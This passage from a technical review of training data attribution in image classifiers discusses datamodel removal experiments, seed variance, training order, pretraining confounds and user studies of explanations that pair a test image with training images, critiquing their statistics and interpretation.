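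They then fitted a linear model, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from the list of training images in the subset:

predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the training images in the subset

A training image's weight estimates how much including it in the training set raises the margin. A penalty pushes weights towards zero, on the assumption that most training images don't matter for a given test image.

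Ilyas and colleagues measured how fragile predictions were for 300 test images. For each one, they removed the training images with the largest weights and retrained several networks, removing more images until the average margin fell below zero. For 20% of the test images, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough. For about half, it took 250 or fewer, although the paper's introduction gives fewer than 200.

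These figures are upper limits, because the search could have missed a smaller set that would also have worked. Retraining confirmed that the prediction changed for more than 90% of the 300 test images.

Ilyas and colleagues compared datamodels with three other ways of choosing which training images to remove: influence functions, TracIn, and distance in the representation of a pretrained network. The best of these needed to remove more than 600 images to change the predictions for 20% of the test images, compared with 40 for datamodels. The distance search resembles the patch search but compares whole images, so its poor result is further evidence that the closest matches are not necessarily the images a prediction depends on.

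A prediction can be easy to change even when the features behind it are not. A network may respond to stripes exactly as before but no longer classify the test image as a zebra, because another class now scores slightly higher. This may be why removing a few hundred training images is enough to change many predictions, while Konz and colleagues removed thousands and found no effect on a concept. To find the source of the stripe feature, a researcher would have to measure the response to stripes as well as the predicted class.

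Changing the labels of training images has a larger effect than removing the images. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, mislabeling 35 chosen training images was enough to change the prediction. When an image is removed, the network can still learn the same thing from the remaining images, but a mislabeled image also trains it toward a different answer. A label-changing experiment can therefore make a prediction seem to depend on fewer images than it does.

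### Effects that do not add up

Most of the methods in the earlier sections score training images one at a time, and a user might add up the scores to estimate the effect of a group. With datamodels, this estimate is good in many cases. Ilyas and colleagues used them to predict the effects of removing groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, and then retrained the networks to measure the actual effects. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images.

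Redundant images are the hard case. The table compares the actual effect of removing several of the ten copies in the ridge regression with the totals from three ways of adding up their individual scores. A datamodel fitted to random halves of a large training set would give each copy a weight of about 0.043, its average effect when some of the other copies are missing too.

| Copies removed | Actual fall in the prediction | Sum of single removal effects | Sum of datamodel weights | Sum of contributions |
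|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.22 | 1.46 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 2.93 |

None of the sums matches the actual fall for every number of copies removed. The single removal effects are accurate for one copy but add up to a fall 37 times too small for all ten. The contributions are accurate for all ten but far too large for any smaller group. The datamodel weights are a compromise and come closest for nine. No set of fixed scores could be accurate for every group size, because removing the last copy causes a fall of 2.4 when the others are gone and 0.008 when they are present.

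Adding up the effects of removing individual images can also overstate their combined effect. Suppose a network learns to distinguish zebras from striped antelopes only if it is trained on two particular photographs together. Removing either one eliminates this ability, so adding the two removal effects counts the same loss twice.

A method can avoid the problem by reporting a group of images with its joint effect. For the zebra, it might report that the prediction changes when these 180 photographs are missing, and that retraining confirmed this. Ilyas and colleagues' search already produces such groups. It doesn't locate the stripes within the photographs, but a researcher could cover the stripes in all of them and retrain, which would test the feature and not just the images. Another group might work equally well, so the report shouldn't present this one as the only source.

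### Variation between random seeds

The removal effect, treated so far as a single number, also depends on a training run's random starting parameters and the random order of its images.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how much each training image changed the loss on each test image in two very small datasets. One had 150 training images from three MNIST classes, and the other had 500 from CIFAR-10. They trained ten small convolutional networks with each training image and ten without it, and took the last five checkpoints of each network. They tested whether the difference in test loss was distinguishable from zero.

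The table shows the average p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the image had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

| Training set | Different starting parameters | Same starting parameters, different order |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST images | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 images | 0.692 | 0.487 |

When the starting parameters varied between training runs, chance could explain the typical effect of removing a training image on both datasets. Fixing the starting parameters made the effect much easier to distinguish from chance on MNIST, but helped much less on CIFAR-10. Results were also noisier for larger networks. On the MNIST images, when only the training order varied, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer network and 0.786 for a partly retrained vision transformer.

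These p-values depend partly on how many networks are retrained. With enough of them, even a tiny effect becomes distinguishable from zero. But the test compares each of 50 checkpoints with each of 50 others as if all 2,500 comparisons were independent, which makes the effects seem more certain than they are. The datasets are also far smaller than usual. One image among 150 should matter more than one among a million, so the effect of removing a single image may be even harder to detect in an ordinary training set.

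For networks trained on the MNIST images from different starting parameters, grad-cos had an average p-value of 0.003, while the removal effect had 0.331. Nguyen and colleagues call such an estimate overconfident. In the same setting, the average scores from grad-cos, grad-dot and influence functions did not correlate with the average removal effects. A grad-cos ranking that is consistent across networks is therefore not evidence that removing the top image would change the prediction. This also limits what Bacha and George's maps can show, because they explain a grad-cos score.

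In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs of images with stable effects, and they recommend trusting attribution only for those pairs. Finding them requires repeated retraining, so the advice is hard to follow with a large network.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how removing an image changes the whole distribution of outputs over many training runs, not only the average. Suppose every network gives the test image a zebra probability of about 70%. When the networks are trained without a certain photograph, half of them give 95% and the other half 45%. The average is still 70%, so a method that compares averages would miss the change.

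In a small regression problem, removing one training point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Retraining also confirmed predictions that removing certain MNIST images would change the variance of an output a lot and its average only a little.

For a classifier, a method could report how often the prediction changes when networks are retrained with and without a group of training images. These counts are more informative than a single score. For example, if the label changed in 6 of 50 networks retrained without the group and in 5 of 50 retrained with it, readers can see that the group made little difference.

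Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC answers questions about one particular network and avoids variation between training runs by fixing the randomness. Its answer applies only to that run, and another run on the same set of photographs might have learned stripes from different ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* draws the general lesson from this kind of work that one should decide what quantity to measure before choosing how to approximate it.

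### The order of training

The order of the images affects more than the noise between runs. It also determines how much of an image's effect survives to the end of training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a formula that follows this effect from one step to the next. For a single parameter, it amounts to

effect after the step = (1 − ηh) × effect before the step + new effect

where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. The new effect is zero unless the image is in the batch. If it is, the new effect is proportional to the gradient of the image's loss at that moment.

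The factor 1 − ηh determines how the effect changes afterwards. Suppose a zebra photograph shifts a parameter, and the network then trains for 20 more steps without the photograph.

| Value of ηh | Share of the effect left after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0 | 100% |
| −0.1 | 673% |

In the first row, training on the other images moves the parameter back towards the value that fits them best, so the photograph's effect fades. Nearly all of that effect would remain if the photograph had appeared in the last batch. In the second row, the photograph's effect lasts because no other image depends on the parameter. This resembles Yang and colleagues' planted patterns, which survived 70 further passes over the unmarked images.

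In the last row, the effect grows. This can happen when a parameter lies between two good values and a small push determines which one it moves towards. So an early photograph could influence which filter becomes a stripe detector, even though later photographs shape that filter more. In a real network, the curvature changes from step to step and many parameters interact, so a photograph's effect may fade in some directions and grow in others.

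An image's gradient shrinks as the network learns to classify it, so even if the network trains on that image a hundred times, most of the image's effect on the weights may come from the first few passes.

A single score for the image does not show any of this. A method that follows the training run can instead report a separate score for each stage, such as the first tenth, the middle and the end. TracIn's checkpoints already provide a rough version. Their separate scores could show that sofas and tents raised the response to stripes early on, and that zebra photographs later linked that response to the class.

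*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers learners whose behaviour affects the data they receive later. For instance, if a classifier selects the next photographs for people to label, an early photograph of a zebra may cause it to request more zebras. The paper therefore attributes the outcome to one occurrence of an example at a given time and counts the resulting change in later data as part of that occurrence's effect.

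### Features learned before the searched images

Pretraining creates the same problem on a larger scale, because the search usually leaves out the images used in that stage. The gorilla study is unusual in checking what the network could do before fine-tuning on labelled gorilla images. Nolting and colleagues fitted the same sex probe to DINOv3, the pretrained network they had started from. The probe separated males from females about as well as it did with the fine-tuned network.

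Fine-tuning changed how the network represents sex. The cosine similarity between the probe directions before and after fine-tuning was about 0.95 in the first layer and about 0.25 in the last. Fine-tuning may have lowered the similarity by rotating the whole representation without changing the information in it, so the researchers applied each probe to the other network. The probes still worked well in most layers but did worse near the output. Fine-tuning seems to have kept a distinction the network already made and changed how the last layers represent it.

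The network also learned to use the distinction to recognise individuals. When Nolting and colleagues shifted a photograph's representation towards the opposite sex, the network's choice of the most similar other gorilla changed to one of that sex in 24% of cases, compared with fewer than 4% for shifts in random directions.

The 45,232 gorilla photographs can therefore show where the probe's boundary came from, and perhaps how the network learned to use sex in identifying gorillas, but not where the network first learned the visual features that separate the sexes.

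Konz and colleagues avoided this problem by training their networks from scratch and searching the entire training set.

A researcher who starts from a pretrained network can fit a probe for the feature before and after fine-tuning, as Nolting and colleagues did. If only the fine-tuned network has the feature, the fine-tuning images are a sensible place to search. If both networks have it, the researcher can report that the feature was present before fine-tuning and limit claims about the searched images to how the network came to use it. Tracing the feature further back requires the pretraining images and, ideally, pretraining checkpoints.

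## What people conclude from paired images

Someone who uses the patch search sees a label and two photographs with a box on each, but not the distance between the two cells or the pretraining images that the search left out. They have to decide whether to believe the label. Kenny and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether the boxes affect that decision.

### The experiment with 163 people

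In one study, 163 people recruited online each saw 32 ImageNet photographs with the network's label and a similar training image next to each photograph. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the label was correct. The label was wrong for 24 of the photographs and correct for the other eight, which served as attention checks.

Kenny and colleagues divided the 24 photographs at random into two sets of 12. Each participant saw one set with boxes that the latent algorithm placed on both images, and the other set without boxes.

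| | A-set | B-set |
|---|---|---|
| 82 people | No boxes | Boxes |
| 81 people | Boxes | No boxes |

This is a sound design, because comparing the two groups' ratings of the same photographs shows the effect of the boxes. But the main difference the paper reports is between the B-set with boxes (average rating 1.93) and the A-set with boxes (1.77; p = 0.03). Both had boxes, so this compares two sets of photographs. Kenny and colleagues say in a footnote that the B-set had higher ratings in general, which could account for the whole difference. They don't report the effect of the boxes across all 24 photographs.

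They then looked for ambiguous photographs, meaning those with a wrong label that people still rated above 2 on average. They found three in the A-set and four in the B-set. The four in the B-set had an average rating of 2.83 without boxes and 3.04 with them (p = 0.036).

This comparison does use the same photographs with and without boxes, but the evidence is weak. The p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only a rise as a possible effect. The two-tailed test used for the main comparison would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results and used the ratings themselves to pick the ambiguous photographs. They also report the effect for only one of the two sets, and with four photographs, it could come from only one or two of them.

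### A pot pie labelled "lemon"

One of the ambiguous photographs shows a pot pie decorated with lemons. The network labelled it "lemon", and the search paired it with a training photograph of a lemon, with a box around the pulp. Kenny and colleagues argue that people can see from the boxes that the network was responding to the lemons and not the pie, so it makes sense for people to rate the label as more correct. They conclude that boxes help people calibrate their judgement of ambiguous labels. They acknowledge the ethical concern that boxes could make errors seem less wrong, but think the effect probably arises because some photographs have several plausible labels.

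That is a reasonable account of the pot pie, since there are lemons in the photograph. To show calibration in general, though, the researchers would need an independent judgement of which labels are defensible, perhaps from other people listing everything they see in each photograph. If the calibration account holds, the boxes should raise the ratings of defensible labels and leave the others unchanged or lower them. Without such a check, a plainer description is that the boxes may have made four wrong labels look slightly more correct.

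The experiment also can't show whether the training image matters, because the boxes appeared on both images or on neither. A box around the lemons on the pie might have had the same effect with no training image.

### Errors that seem less wrong

An earlier experiment from the same research group suggests that similar training images can make errors more acceptable even without boxes. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) showed 349 people a network's labels for handwritten digits. Some participants saw the three nearest training digits, others saw three unrelated digits, and all of them rated the labels from 1 to 5.

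| Average correctness rating | Nearest digits | Unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, first experiment | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Wrong labels, second experiment | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Correct labels, first experiment | 4.73 | 4.67 |

Only the differences for wrong labels were statistically significant. Nearly everyone can read digits, so participants could see that these labels were wrong, but they still rated them a little higher. Ford and colleagues suggest that the nearest digits showed the network working consistently from misleading examples. If so, people may have been rating how understandable the mistake was. But when the researchers asked separately how reasonable each label was, the nearest digits had no consistent effect.

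People's trust in the system as a whole depended on how many errors they saw, and the nearest digits didn't change it. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes another experiment with digits, in which similar examples made errors seem "less incorrect" but didn't affect how people rated correct labels.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Giang Nguyen and various colleagues have run four studies in which people accepted or rejected each label a network gave. This is a more direct test of whether people can catch the network's mistakes, which ratings don't show.

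In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people without special training to judge whether a network had labeled images correctly. Everyone saw the network's label and confidence score, and some also saw a heatmap or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.1% with the nearest images and 72.4% with the confidence score alone. On photographs of dog breeds, the nearest images lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. Two thirds of the test images had wrong labels, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than either group did on dogs.

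Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested the effect of boxes on 709 participants. They built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that compare a photograph with training images using five pairs of matching patches. Participants saw up to five training images from the predicted class, with or without boxes marking the patches. Half of the labels were wrong.

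| Accuracy of participants | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest training images | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 77.2% | 69.7% |

Showing the boxes significantly improved accuracy on birds but not on ImageNet, where people did best with no explanation. That last result may be partly due to the images, since the group without explanations judged a different classifier's labels.

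The comparison between showing and hiding boxes gives better evidence about boxes than the 163-person experiment, because it measures accuracy and uses far more images. However, its boxes mark patches that the classifier used to choose its label, unlike those from the patch search. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected more labels when they saw boxes on background or other uninformative patches. A box from the patch search could also make people doubt a label, but it would be less reliable evidence of how the network reached its prediction.

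### Better judgement or more caution

People who reject more wrong labels may have become better at recognising errors or just more suspicious of every label. A measure from the psychology of perception, d′ ("d-prime"), helps to separate the two. It is the share of correct labels that people accept minus the share of wrong labels they accept, with each share first converted to a position on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that people accept wrong labels as often as correct ones. In the standard model behind the measure, becoming more suspicious of every label leaves d′ unchanged.

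The table below gives d′ for the bird results from 2022 and for two later studies. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 60 people five training images, either all from the predicted class or one from each of the five most probable classes. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,400 decisions from 18 machine-learning experts. Some of the experts could choose which patches CHM-Corr compared and see how its label changed.

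| Explanation | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: none | 89.9% | 58.8% | 1.05 |
| 2022: nearest training images | 96.3% | 66.8% | 1.35 |
| 2022: CHM-Corr with boxes | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.17 |
| 2023: predicted class only | 91.0% | 77.7% | 0.58 |
| 2023: five classes | 79.8% | 50.7% | 0.82 |
| 2024: CHM-Corr with boxes | 85.2% | 39.9% | 1.30 |
| 2024: the same, with a choice of patches | 86.8% | 40.6% | 1.35 |

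In the 2022 study, people who saw the nearest training images accepted more correct and more wrong labels than those who saw no explanation. With CHM-Corr's boxes, people accepted fewer of both. The change in d′ from 1.05 to 1.17 is small, so much of the improvement in accuracy may have come from people being more cautious. The d′ values come from group averages, and the groups saw different images, so small differences mean little. The higher d′ for the nearest images is therefore weak evidence that they helped people recognise errors, and people still accepted two thirds of the wrong labels.

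Showing images from several classes had a clearer benefit. When people saw examples from only the predicted class, they accepted more than three quarters of the wrong labels, probably because they didn't know how similar other species look. Examples from five classes raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 64.6%. People also rejected more correct labels, but they got better at telling correct labels from wrong ones (d′ rose), so caution probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

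In the 2022 study, people accepted 81.5% of all labels, right and wrong, and 66.8% of the wrong ones. The 2023 paper incorrectly gives 81.5% as the share of wrong labels accepted, which makes the problem with single-class examples look worse than it was.

The result still matters for the patch search, because nearly all of its matches come from the predicted class. A user could also search for the closest patch in the second most probable class. If that patch matches the test region just as well, the first pair is poor evidence for the label.

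In the 2024 study, letting people choose the patches made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73.6% with the choice and 72.7% without. When the classifier kept a wrong label after participants picked new patches, they rejected that label only 52.6% of the time. When the label changed to the correct one, they rejected the original 65.4% of the time. Participants seem to have taken an unchanged label as a sign that it was right, even though a classifier can repeat a mistake.

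### Prototype explanations

Studies of prototype networks also find that people believe many wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each for *HIVE*. When people saw ProtoPNet's predictions one at a time with their matching patches, they found 73.2% of the correct predictions convincing, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones.

In a harder test, participants saw the explanations for four possible classes without the class names and had to pick the correct one. When the network's prediction was right, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. Hiding the names kept people from relying on what they already knew about birds, so the test measured what they could learn from the patches.

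Kim and colleagues also asked people how similar the paired patches looked. For ProtoTree, people's answers had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's similarity scores, and for ProtoPNet there was no significant relationship. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that a network can give patches high similarity scores for reasons a person can't see. After people learned their test results, their average rating of how well they understood the explanations fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

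*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, although many of these networks don't classify images that way. It also argues that people's detailed ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. These criticisms are fair, especially those of the similarity ratings. But showing the full explanation might not help, since ProtoPNet uses ten prototypes for each class and HIVE's researchers simplified the display after pilot studies.

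More recent work has not solved the problem. *EPIC* (2025) adds prototypes to an already trained network. In its user study, people recognised correct predictions better than chance on both ImageNet and bird images but had difficulty identifying wrong ones. In a second study, participants did better than chance at choosing between explanations for the network's two most likely classes.

*ProDG* (2026), a method that generates its prototype images, used an easier test. Participants had to distinguish an explanation based on the most strongly activated classes from one based on random classes. The paper concludes that the explanations retain information useful for telling classes apart. But a wrong prediction is often a similar species, which would be much harder to reject than a random class.

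### "Learned from this image" as a causal claim

None of these studies tested whether people think the training image caused the prediction. Kenny and colleagues describe the boxed lemon as the place where the network "learned" the feature. Someone who takes this literally might expect the network to stop calling the pie a lemon if it were trained without that photograph.

The instructions in these experiments could encourage this belief. Ford and colleagues told the participants who saw the nearest digits that the network had learned its classification from numbers labelled by people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses AI models in place of human participants, introduces two similar census records as coming from the data "that the AI learned from". That is true of the whole dataset, but a reader could easily think it refers to those two records in particular. Kim and colleagues avoided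 this by calling the training set "previously-seen photos".

Research on other kinds of explanation gives some reason for concern. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), people tended to assume that the factors in an explanation of a house price or a health prediction caused the outcome. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) describes an experiment on whether people see a feature as more of a cause after learning how changing it would change the prediction. Both studies concern causes in the world, such as whether weight causes diabetes, not the effect of a training image on a network.

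*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) argues that people can interpret influential training examples as causes of how a model represents an input. For example, if an explanation for the label "carnivore" shows a training photograph of a tiger, a user might infer which of the animal's features the model relies on. This argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often people make the inference.

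For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed 10 people who work with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers. They asked what people need from training data attribution but did not ask how people interpret it. Participants generally preferred results for groups of training examples to results for single examples. Group results suit the many features that a network learns from redundant images.

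An experiment could test whether people read the pairing as causal by showing each participant the same two images with one of two captions, "learned from this image" or "similar to this image", then asking what label the network would give if it were retrained without the training image. If more people expected a different label after seeing the first caption, its wording would be conveying a causal claim, and retraining the network would show whether that claim was true.
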